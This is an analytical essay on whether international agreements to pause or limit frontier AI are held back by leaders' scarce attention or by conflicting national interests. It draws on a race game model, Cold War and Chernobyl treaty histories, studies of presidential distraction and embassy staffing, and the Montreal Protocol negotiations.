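Here s is the country's own level of safety and r is its rival's. The level is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. C is the harm that disaster does to each country, on a scale where winning safely counts as 1. W, which runs from 0 to 1, is the winner's advantage, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.

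Take two evenly matched countries with W at 1. At one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty, a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The formula then gives these payoffs to either country:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
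| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would gain from pausing together. Critics of a moratorium have this situation in mind. When C is 3, a country does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races, so the outcome depends on trust. When C is 10, it should pause even if its rival does not. The shifts between these three situations happen when C is about 1.6 and about 8.9. If one country is well ahead, there is also a range of values of C for which the leader pauses and the other country races to catch up.

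Roussel and colleagues emphasise that governments act on the cost they perceive. A government that has never studied the danger may behave as if C were 1, and close study could raise its estimate to 3 without making it any less selfish. In this case attention changes what the government wants, so a simple contrast between attention and interests is incomplete.

The same formula can also be used against them. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, two evenly matched countries will each pause if the other does once C passes about 0.8. If both governments put C at 1.2, they could therefore agree to stop. But if further briefings convince them that the winner takes everything (W = 1), this threshold rises to about 1.6 and they race. Attention therefore helps only if it raises the perceived danger enough to outweigh any increase in the perceived prize.

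The model also assumes that countries that pause can build superintelligence later with no risk of losing control. This favors pausing, since a real halt might leave the technical problem unsolved. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single player that chooses once. They acknowledge that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could make a moratorium impractical even if it served both sides. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

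Their evidence that governments are becoming more worried is weaker than their mathematics. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order, the first AI safety summit and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this dates from 2023 and 2024. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the years since as a retreat from safety towards competitiveness.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, also believes that study would change minds. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. He describes political will as developing in four steps. A policymaker learns that serious people are worried, becomes convinced, pushes for safety, and finally does so even when that means giving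 something up. Only the last step is political will in the sense used so far. The first is closer to attention, so despite the essay's title, he is largely arguing that attention is missing.

Segerie says that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums were not on the first step. He and his colleagues also searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518 and "superintelligence" in 15. But those figures describe the organisations that wrote in, not governments. His other estimates rest on his own meetings, and he warns readers that his think tank does the kind of advocacy he recommends.

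Some evidence suggests that briefings persuade lawmakers. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. The figures are the group's own, and lawmakers who accept such a meeting may already be sympathetic. Supporting a campaign is also a much smaller commitment for a member of parliament than accepting foreign inspectors would be for a government.

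Whether argument can settle the matter depends partly on what people disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. New evidence can in principle change forecasts, but Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project brought small groups of opposing experts together for months and produced little convergence. Podcast guests also lack the economic and military interests that governments have to protect.

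Segerie's count for the US Congress is consistent with either limited attention or conflicting interests. By mid-2026, he reports, 40 members had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. He puts about three on the top step, willing to push for safety even when it hurts their own interests. Many of the others may have only recently started thinking about the subject and could still reach that step. They may also have thought about it and decided they had too much to lose.

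## The case that crises make agreement possible

Supporters of the crisis view think governments seldom accept limits on themselves until a danger has hurt or badly frightened them. A disaster can lead leaders to make time for an issue and give them a reason to compromise on it. This view would explain why briefings win over individual lawmakers without producing a treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues reach this position from the interests view. They think quick progress may become feasible only when doing nothing harms the interests of governments and companies too much. They do not want a crisis, but they want governments to have plans ready for one.

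### How a crisis could break a deadlock

The prime minister in the earlier example dropped her talks on frontier AI when war broke out next door. Suppose that instead of a war, an AI system that manages electricity grids fails, and cities go dark in her country and in the two countries she was negotiating with. AI jumps from 45 to 95 on her staff's scale of urgency, and it does the same in the other two capitals. All three governments then have the subject on their agendas at once, which diplomats might otherwise have spent years trying to arrange. Only a crisis in the same field as the risk helps in this way, because the blackout raises AI's own score, while the war raised the score that AI needed to stay on her agenda.

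The blackout also makes it harder for a leader to refuse an agreement. Before it, she could turn foreign inspectors away without any voter noticing, but now she has to explain why nobody outside the company had tested the system. In the game-theory model of an AI race, this would be a rise in C, the perceived harm from losing control.

Finally, people who normally block decisions lose some of their power to do so. According to the Chatham House paper, authority in a crisis tends to pass temporarily to a few officials, regulators or technical experts, who can act fast if others accept their right to decide. A defence minister who had kept inspectors out for years might find no colleague willing to back him during the crisis. But the opportunity is short, because leaders turn to something else, opponents regroup, or another crisis starts.

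Because a crisis does all this at once, an agreement that follows one does not by itself show what had prevented agreement before. Leaders may have lacked time, or they may have lacked a reason to compromise.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 the United States detected Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had signed two agreements.

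The first agreement set up the hotline, a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders for emergencies. The State Department's narrative in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* shows that the idea predated the Cuban missile crisis. In April 1962 the United States had included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty, and in July the Soviet Union had proposed something similar. But the Soviet proposal was part of a programme of general disarmament that Moscow would not split up. In December, after the crisis, American diplomats argued that governments could adopt such measures one at a time. The two sides signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. It provided for a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and each side promised to deliver messages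 promptly to its own leader. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the United States used the line to prevent misunderstandings about the movements of its Mediterranean fleet.

The hotline fits the crisis view very well. The crisis had exposed a specific problem, slow communication between leaders, and the agreement fixed it at almost no cost to either side.

The second agreement, the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty, fits the argument less well. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958 but got stuck on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hated the idea, and later wrote that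 inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

On 27 August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and the British presented two draft treaties. One banned all nuclear tests and provided for inspections. The other allowed underground tests but banned those in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which existing sensors could detect well enough. The Soviet Union immediately rejected both.

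In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, James Goodby, who worked on the talks for the agency, writes that people generally consider the missile crisis the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a test ban. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, under the impression that an American negotiator had privately said three would be enough. President Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept so few, since the United States had recently been asking for twenty. The two governments and Britain met in New York in January 1963, three months after the crisis. Both leaders wanted a treaty and were giving it their personal attention, but the talks collapsed because they could not agree on inspections.

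Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, restarted the talks in March by urging Kennedy to send envoys to Moscow. Other subjects were competing for Kennedy's time. His secretary of state preferred a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, and a senior adviser thought Khrushchev was too preoccupied with China to discuss tests. On 10 April, Kennedy's national security adviser told London that the president had not had time to read the draft letter to Khrushchev. Kennedy then dealt with it himself, and he and Macmillan sent a joint letter five days later.

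In July Khrushchev said publicly that he could accept a ban that left out underground tests. Leaving them out removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The envoys started work in Moscow on 15 July, used the text from the previous August and finished on 25 July. The three governments signed on 5 August.

The crisis therefore helped, but it did not settle the dispute over inspectors, which the negotiators dropped. Goodby also cites the Soviet quarrel with China and pressure from Soviet scientists as reasons Khrushchev changed his mind. He gives much of the credit for having a text ready to the agency where he used to work. He may be biased towards it, but the dates support him on this.

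### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, which angered many Western governments.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acted quickly after the Chernobyl explosion. Its *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that its board decided on 21 May to have two agreements drafted. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August. The member states adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately.

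The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to inform the IAEA and any country the accident may affect "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and whatever else other governments need to protect their people. This convention came into force on 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The second convention, on assistance, came into force the following February. It sets out how a country can ask for help, but according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each country decides whether it can give any and on what terms.

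Five months is fast for a treaty, and some of the speed came from earlier work. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the notification convention drew on 1984 IAEA guidelines that the Soviet Union had helped write. When asked what difference the convention would have made in April, Hans Blix, who ran the agency, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". Governments had known what to do but had not bound themselves to do it, which suggests that the subject mainly lacked attention before Chernobyl.

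The negotiators also kept the terms modest. The duty to notify does not cover nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised separately to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. A country must report an accident only if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred that proposal to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The head of the Soviet delegation said his government had delayed because it did not realise that contamination would leave the country. A government that made the same mistake again could argue that it had broken no rule.

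### What Chatham House found in three other crises

Chatham House examined three more recent crises to find out why some produce lasting rules and others do not.

The main example of a crisis leading to international agreement is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at the same time. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to support the financial system. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. They also agreed on Basel III, which sets out how much capital banks must hold. Under a related scheme, regulators score the world's most important banks, and any bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

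The paper attributes this success to four conditions: the crisis hurt every major power, the institutions already existed, experts understood what had caused the crisis, and a few people had the authority to act quickly. The result was unfair to poorer countries, which suffered from the crisis but had little say in the rules that followed.

The second crisis was WannaCry, ransomware that locked computer files and demanded payment in bitcoin. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In Britain it hit over a third of National Health Service trusts, where staff had to cancel appointments and operations, and it cost the service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber attacks, and international criticism helped establish that hospitals should be off limits.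 Chatham House counts this as a domestic success, but it found little change in international governance because no international institution had responsibility for such an attack or a procedure for handling one.

COVID-19 was by far the largest of the three, with more than 7 million officially reported deaths and perhaps 19 to 36 million estimated excess deaths. The World Health Organization could advise governments but not compel them. Governments argued about where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement they finally adopted in 2025 either omitted commitments on sharing vaccines and paying for preparation or made them non-binding.

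Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to agreement when governments can give more power to institutions and experts they already have. This is plausible, but three cases cannot show which of the four conditions matters. The paper also judges the conditions already knowing how each case turned out. The World Health Organization existed before COVID-19 and had a procedure for declaring emergencies. If governments had cooperated, people would now cite it as an example of an institution that was ready in time.

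Chernobyl fits two of the conditions poorly. The accident did the most harm in the Soviet Union, and other governments could easily blame the Soviet Union for it. Governments still reached agreement, probably because they asked so little of the Soviet Union. West European governments estimated their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union refused to consider paying, and the conventions did not require it to. Blix said only that the IAEA might take up the "difficult" question of liability later.

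### Crises that brought no agreement

A test of whether crises make agreement possible is fairer if it includes disasters that no agreement followed, as well as the many that preceded famous treaties. Hiroshima is one example, since the later talks on controlling atomic energy failed, and the history of the test ban contains three more.

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the crew died. The crisis was directly about nuclear testing, and it had victims whom newspapers could photograph. Burr and Montford quote President Eisenhower telling his National Security Council that May that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a moratorium on testing might help. But the Atomic Energy Commission denied that fallout did any harm. Both the commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing,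 and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not stop testing until 1958, and they did not sign a treaty until 1963.

In the spring of 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly agreed on a nuclear test ban that also covered the larger underground tests. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal at that month's summit in Paris disappeared. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

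The table sets these cases beside the others.

| Crisis | What existed beforehand | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky Dragon, 1954 | The idea of a test ban, but no agreed plan | None for four years |
| U-2, 1960 | Most of the terms of a partial ban | Near-agreement lost |
| Berlin, 1961 | A moratorium on testing | Moratorium collapsed |
| Cuba, 1962 | A draft treaty and proposals for a hotline | Hotline and limited test ban |
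| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA guidelines | Two conventions |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the G20 and a stability forum | Financial Stability Board and Basel III |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No responsible international body | Clearer norms |
| COVID-19, 2020 | A health agency without powers of enforcement | A weak agreement in 2025 |

Preparation preceded every success in the table, but it was not enough in 1960, even though negotiators had settled most of the terms. The U-2 and Berlin crises made each side trust the other less without making nuclear tests look any more dangerous. The missile crisis also set the two powers against each other, but it made both of them fear nuclear war itself, which may be why it helped. Nobody could have been confident in advance that it would. These eight crises are not a random sample, so the share that ended in agreement does not show how often crises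 lead to agreement.

The near-agreement of 1960 also counts against the idea that governments need a crisis. Without one, they came close to a broader ban than the one they later reached after a crisis. However, they still had to settle the number of inspections, the issue that wrecked the talks in January 1963, so the deal might have failed even if the spy plane had not been shot down. A clearer exception is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals. The American-led draft had been ready for years, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, and governments adopted it when their positions came together, without waiting for a disaster.

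### What the agreements asked of governments

Most of the agreements in the table demanded little. Under the hotline agreement, two governments maintain some equipment and pass on messages. Under the Chernobyl conventions, member governments share information and may offer help. None of these duties restricts what a government can build or use.

The test ban stopped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from carrying out atmospheric tests they wanted to do, although France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. This was well worth having, since a study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the treaty did not slow the arms race, because the tests moved underground. Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground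 testing routine. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty only after the White House had met their conditions, including some on further testing.

Basel III also has real force, but it limits banks. Governments rarely regard a bank's freedom to take risks as vital to their military security, whereas many regard frontier AI as vital to it.

If this record is a guide, a serious AI accident would be most likely to produce a duty to report such accidents and a direct line between the governments concerned. Agreement on foreign inspectors would be much harder to reach. In 1963, frightened leaders secured a test ban treaty by leaving inspectors out, which was possible because sensors could detect most kinds of nuclear test from a distance. If forbidden work on AI cannot be detected in a comparable way, negotiators will not be able to leave inspectors out of a treaty that bans it.

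### If the first crisis is an AI crisis

The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than Chernobyl or the financial crisis, so nobody yet knows how governments would respond to an AI disaster on that scale. Wilkinson and colleagues list several possible disasters, including a new disease designed with AI's help, autonomous weapons that pick the wrong target and start a conflict, and a failure at the main AI providers that brings down banks, hospitals and food distribution at the same time.

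A disaster can lead to an agreement only if governments survive it able to negotiate. In 1962 they did, and Goodby thinks luck played a big part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first serious AI accident has a 50 per cent chance of being too small to prompt action, a 40 per cent chance of being frightening but recoverable, and a 10 per cent chance of being too large to recover from. If half of the recoverable accidents lead to an agreement, governments that wait for this accident have a 20 per cent chance of an agreement and a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity could not recover from an AI system beyond its control will put the chance of catastrophe higher and find waiting even less attractive.

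Governments might also blame a rival. If a power grid fails because of an AI system, it may take weeks to establish whether the system malfunctioned, a criminal misused it or a foreign state sabotaged it. Private companies hold most of the evidence and may be slow to share it. In the meantime, politicians who already distrust China or the United States can easily blame that country. The accident could then leave each side more suspicious and more determined to get ahead, as the U-2 affair did. Governments could also disagree about the cause even though they face the same danger, as they did over the origin of COVID-19.

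Agreement would be more likely after an accident that had a clear cause and hurt both Americans and Chinese. Even then, negotiators would need something to work from. In 1963 they had a draft treaty that was almost a year old, and in 1986 they had guidelines and an agency with decades of experience. Wilkinson and colleagues judged in March 2026 that no international institution yet looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis. Somebody has to prepare the institutions and drafts before the crisis, while leaders are busy with other things.

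## Whether officials can carry an agreement while leaders are busy

If officials can negotiate an AI agreement without their leaders, the leaders' crowded agendas matter much less than the attention view implies. Talks could continue through a war or an election, and if they failed, conflicting interests would be a more likely reason than leaders' lack of time. But if some of the work needs leaders in person, their limited time can hold up an agreement that every government wants.

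Two studies of American diplomacy seem at first to conflict on this question. Both use presidential elections as the distraction, because a campaign takes up a president's time on dates that don't depend on events abroad.

### Presidents' diaries before an election

Lindsey and Hobbs (2015), in *Presidential Effort And International Outcomes*, looked for evidence of the executive bottleneck. If it exists, presidents should do less diplomacy and get worse results when a campaign makes their time more valuable at home.

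Lindsey and Hobbs measured presidents' time using the Presidential Daily Diary, a log of each president's meetings and calls. They used software to search the scanned pages and count an entry as foreign policy if it contained certain names or keywords. On 8 February 1977, for example, it picked out Jimmy Carter's two-minute call to his defence secretary, two short meetings with his national security adviser and a longer one with the secretary of state and two Chinese officials. Across 633 months of records, presidents spent about eight hours a month less on foreign policy from June to November of an election year, a total of 48 hours, or roughly one long working week.

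The count is rough because it counts an emergency call in the middle of the night the same as a routine call of equal length, the software misread some pages, and the diaries have gaps.

Lindsey and Hobbs measured results by collecting reports of dealings between countries from ten newspapers and scoring them on the Goldstein scale, which began as a poll of experts in international relations. The scale runs from −10 for the most hostile events to +10 for the most cooperative. Border patrols exchanging fire score −10, an official complaint −2, hosting a visit 2.8 and military cooperation 7.4. They then averaged the scores each month for dealings among countries that voted much as the United States did at the United Nations. This average fell by about 0.25 to 0.30 during presidential campaigns.

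The dip is small on a 20-point scale, but an average over dozens of countries does not move much. Lindsey and Hobbs compare it with the decline in relations between the United States and France, which averaged 2.11 from 1948 to 1958 and 1.86 from 1959 to 1969, after Charles de Gaulle came to power. The dip across the whole bloc during a campaign is about as large. The comparison only illustrates size, since much else changed over those two decades. By contrast, the score for Egypt and Israel rose by 3.23 with the Camp David Accords.

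The evidence linking the lost hours to the extra conflict is weaker than the evidence for either finding. Month by month, the time a president spent on foreign policy was not significantly related to conflict in the bloc. Lindsey and Hobbs warn against reading much into this, because a quarrel between allies also draws the president's attention back to foreign policy. When they looked only at countries with a formal defence pact with the United States, the dip shrank to between 0.10 and 0.16 and could be due to chance.

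An election also changes how a president wants to use the time available. Payne (2020), in *Presidents, Politics, and Military Strategy*, argues that electoral considerations led George W. Bush and Barack Obama to delay unpopular decisions about the war in Iraq. A president who postpones an awkward call to an ally until after the vote may have had time to make it but preferred to avoid the trouble. Lindsey and Hobbs found that the dip was no larger when the president's approval rating was low. This counts against the idea that fear of losing office causes the dip, although popular presidents avoid trouble too.

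If campaigning takes time away from foreign policy, presidents running for re-election should cut their foreign policy hours more than those leaving office. Presidents seeking re-election cut about ten hours a month and the others one to five, depending on the method. The extra conflict also appeared mainly in re-election years. But this evidence is weak. Only four of the elections had a president who was not running, and in two of them, 1952 and 1968, international conditions had contributed to the decision not to run. The diaries are also sparse for parts of Lyndon Johnson's presidency and for Ronald Reagan's last year. Even a clear difference would leave the cause uncertain, because a departing president has both more time and less reason to worry about voters.

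### What embassies sign while the White House is distracted

Malis and Thrall (2025) argue in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* that diplomats posted abroad want agreements with their host country more than the White House does, partly from conviction and partly because a signed agreement helps them win promotion. A distracted White House gives them more freedom, but an embassy needs enough capable staff to use that freedom.

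Malis and Thrall studied more than 5,000 executive agreements that the United States signed with individual countries from 1989 to 2016. An executive agreement binds the United States under international law as firmly as a treaty but needs no Senate vote. About 95 per cent of American international agreements since the 1930s have taken this form. They matched the agreements with State Department directories of the senior officers at each embassy. Across 165 countries, the United States signed an average of 0.52 agreements per country every half-year, or about one a year.

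The paper treats the second halves of 1992, 1996, 2004 and 2012, when a president was running for re-election, as periods of low attention. Its count of presidential trips abroad supports this choice, since presidents travelled least in those months. In these periods, the gap in signings between larger and smaller embassies widened. For two embassies seven officers apart (one standard deviation), it widened by about 0.18 agreements per half-year, which the paper describes as 18 percentage points.

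The method removes any rise or fall that all embassies share in a given half-year, so it can only detect changes in the gap between them. It cannot show whether distraction produces more agreements in total. The invented figures below show two quite different ways the gap could widen by 0.18.

| | Smaller embassy | Larger embassy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary half-year | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
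| Re-election, larger embassy does more | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Re-election, smaller embassy does less | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

In the second row, diplomats use their freedom to sign more agreements. In the third, work stalls wherever there are too few people to keep it going. Malis and Thrall favour an explanation closer to the second, but their estimate fits both. It does support the claim that staff matter more when leaders are distracted.

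Staff experience mattered as well as staff numbers. Embassies whose leading officers had served 3.6 years longer (again one standard deviation) gained a further 0.13 to 0.14 agreements in re-election periods, and an extra 1.25 years of experience in the region added about 0.08. Time in the current post made no clear difference. Specialist attachés also seem to help. The chance of an agreement on a given subject with a given country was about 4.5 per cent in any half-year. Having an attaché for that subject, such as an aviation or health official, raised this chance by 1 to 1.3 percentage points more in re-election periods than at other times.

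The main figure is imprecise, however, as the published standard error implies a range from almost zero to about 0.34 agreements for seven more officers. The study also covers only four re-election periods, so anything else that favoured large embassies in those months could produce a similar result.

Malis and Thrall tested two other explanations. The first is that presidents might want agreements to show to voters. But the effect came from agreements on subjects such as defence and science, and there was little effect for agreements on trade or tax, which would please domestic businesses more directly. The second is that governments might hurry to finish agreements before a new president could abandon them. The rush should then be greatest when a president is certain to leave, but large embassies gained no similar advantage at those times. This second test compares only two re-elections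 with two departures.

### Routine work and concessions

The two studies can both be right. If the third row of the table is closer to the truth, they don't even appear to conflict, because distraction both worsens relations between allies and reduces what small embassies achieve. If the second row is closer, the studies most likely appear to conflict because they measure different kinds of work.

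Most of the agreements in the second study are routine. The largest group, 1,635 agreements on defence, mainly covers things like buying equipment, exchanging information and training soldiers. Of the 1,393 agreements whose signers Malis and Thrall could identify, embassy staff signed 48 per cent, and the State Department as a whole, including its embassies, signed 63 per cent. An ambassador can arrange for two air forces to share spare parts without asking the president what the country is prepared to give up. But settling a public quarrel between two allies requires someone to back down, and they may be willing to do that for a president but not for an ambassador.

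This reconciliation is plausible, but neither study tests it, because neither separates contested questions from routine ones. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith, whom Malis and Thrall quote, goes further, saying that even major negotiations can take place with relatively little presidential oversight. Even in those negotiations, the president may still have to make one decision that nobody else can.

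Some diplomats have found a leader's inattention useful. Paul Gardner, a former ambassador, recalled that American diplomats in Indonesia had more freedom to act in the early 1970s because the Nixon White House was absorbed in Vietnam. In Algeria in the late 1960s, an economic officer named Michael Ely could get no clear instructions from Washington, so he negotiated a $28 million commodities agreement on his own initiative. Just before the signing, a dispute over the expropriation of an American's farm drew political attention to Algeria. Ely could not save the agreement, and it never took effect.

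Leaders also have a reason to limit what they delegate. Malis and Thrall expect embassies to concede more than Washington would to reach an agreement. Those extra concessions hardly matter in an agreement on spare parts, but they would matter a great deal in one that admits foreign inspectors to AI laboratories. The American officials who run the AI talks with China could probably agree on their own what counts as an AI incident and whom to call about one, but a deal to loosen chip controls in return for inspections would have to go to the president.

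### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer shows how far officials could go before they needed their leaders. The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light. In May 1985, a report in the journal *Nature* described a large hole in the layer and attributed the hole to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Governments agreed to cut back on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987.

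For the first half-year of formal talks, the American delegation negotiated without Reagan's involvement. It worked under a Circular 175 authority, the State Department's standard permission to negotiate, which an under-secretary had approved in November 1986. According to a later memorandum to Reagan from the Domestic Policy Council, a Cabinet committee, the delegation took part in three negotiating sessions under this authority. By the end of April 1987 the chairman of the talks had produced a draft that followed the structure the Americans had proposed. It would freeze production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 per cent and later by a further 30 per cent.

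In early 1987, the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and officials from several other departments began to question the science and the cost to industry. Some agencies had approved the original permission "at various staff levels", so their heads had probably never committed themselves. The Cabinet had saved time by delegating the decision in November, but it had to spend that time on the issue the following spring.

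In *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the deputy secretary of state that a council meeting on 20 May had failed to settle the dispute. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), George Shultz, the secretary of state, then urged Edwin Meese, the attorney general and chair of the council, to take the matter to the president "without further delay". Meese wanted to hear from more of the Cabinet first.

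The council met Reagan on 18 June. He wrote in his diary that he had to decide on instructions for the delegation and added, "Right now I don't have the answers." The council's memorandum divided the subject into ten issues and recorded which agencies supported each option. The council was unanimous on five of them. The hardest issue was whether to seek the further 30 per cent cut.

| Position on the further 30 per cent cut | Agencies in favour |
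|---|---|
| Automatic, unless two thirds of the treaty's members vote to cancel it | State Department, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Only if a majority of members vote for it | Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, the trade representative and the environmental quality council |
| Do not schedule it yet | Commerce, Interior and the White House science office |

Reagan saw the memorandum on 24 June and initialled the first option, which two of the eleven agencies supported. He also approved the automatic 20 per cent cut as written, although the Defense and Commerce departments had wanted to leave out CFC 113, which had military uses and no available substitute. Shultz could argue against Hodel and the Pentagon but had no power to overrule them.

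The delegation had its instructions before the next session opened on 29 June. According to the White House's *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum* (1987), addressed to Reagan, the negotiators would bring back a draft for final approval before the September conference. The conference adopted the protocol on 16 September, largely on American terms. The Senate then approved it unanimously, according to TIME. EPA's *Montreal Protocol*, a list of the agency's documents, includes a 5 April 1988 statement on American ratification.

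Reagan was busy in June 1987. Congress was holding daily hearings on the Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. Yet he needed only one council meeting and a memorandum to initial to settle the American position. His officials had already done the scientific and drafting work, persuaded other governments, and reduced the dispute to questions he could answer in an afternoon. A shortage of leaders' time therefore need not prevent an agreement if officials prepare the decision well and somebody of Shultz's rank insists that it be made.

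Someone who blames conflicting interests could argue, with good evidence, that Reagan found time because the agreement suited his country. The president's Council of Economic Advisers was sceptical at first, but in May it estimated that the freeze and the first cut would bring benefits about 100 times their cost and prevent 992,900 deaths in the United States. Without an international agreement, Congress or the courts might have forced cuts on American companies alone. The National Security Archive says nobody quite knows what changed Reagan's mind between 18 and 24 June, but suggests that both the economists' figures and Shultz's private lobbying played a part. If the figures persuaded him, close study had changed what the government thought its interests were.

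### Fewer diplomats to delegate to

Leaders also need staff to delegate to. In July 2025 the State Department sent dismissal notices to more than 1,300 employees based in the United States. The Foreign Service had 13,790 officers in January 2020, about two thirds of them abroad.

The people who received the notices worked in domestic offices, so the results from embassies don't directly show what these cuts will do. But domestic offices have to approve what embassies negotiate. The Circular 175 procedure requires any agency that wants to negotiate an international agreement to coordinate with the State Department and get authority from the secretary or a deputy. With fewer people to check drafts and answer questions, approval may take longer even if the president is happy to leave the negotiation to the embassy.

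If cuts did reach the embassies, Malis and Thrall's estimate suggests that the loss would be greatest when the White House was busy with something else. An embassy that lost seven senior officers would also lose the extra 0.18 agreements per half-year that its size brought in re-election periods. A government that cuts its diplomatic staff therefore depends more on its leader's time. Dismissing experienced officers would probably do more harm than leaving junior posts empty.

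For an AI agreement with a major rival, total staff numbers may matter less than having a few dozen specialists. Governments usually send a high-level representative or a special team to negotiate a major treaty, and embassies do little of the work. A small team inside a shrinking department could prepare a good AI agreement if the department kept people who understood both the technology and the other side's politics. The finding about attachés also suggests this, though it concerns subjects such as farming and aviation, where governments have had specialists for decades.

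### Rivals and new risks

Neither study covers a new security risk between rivals. The diary study finds its effect among countries friendly to the United States, in a period that ended in 1993. The embassy study includes agreements with rivals but does not examine them separately, and most of its agreements concern familiar subjects. Both studies measure distraction only in American presidents, while an AI agreement would also need decisions from leaders in China and other countries.

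Leaders' limited time could delay agreements between rivals more than agreements between allies. Officials who concede too much to a rival may be accused of endangering the country, whereas with an ally they risk an embarrassing correction, so they refer more questions to leaders when dealing with rivals. They also refer more questions when a risk is new, because they have no earlier agreement to consult about which concessions are normal. However, a leader who regards AI as a contest with a rival is unlikely to be too busy to deal with it, and may simply refuse an agreement.

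The records of a negotiation could help show whether the obstacle was leaders' lack of attention or their governments' interests. Negotiators cable home for instructions when they reach a question they cannot settle, so historians could measure how long each reply took and read what it said. Attention was the obstacle if questions sat unanswered for months and leaders accepted the compromise once they looked at it, whereas refusals within days would point to interests. Slow refusals would be harder to interpret. Governments keep such cables secret for decades, but former negotiators could describe the delays much sooner.

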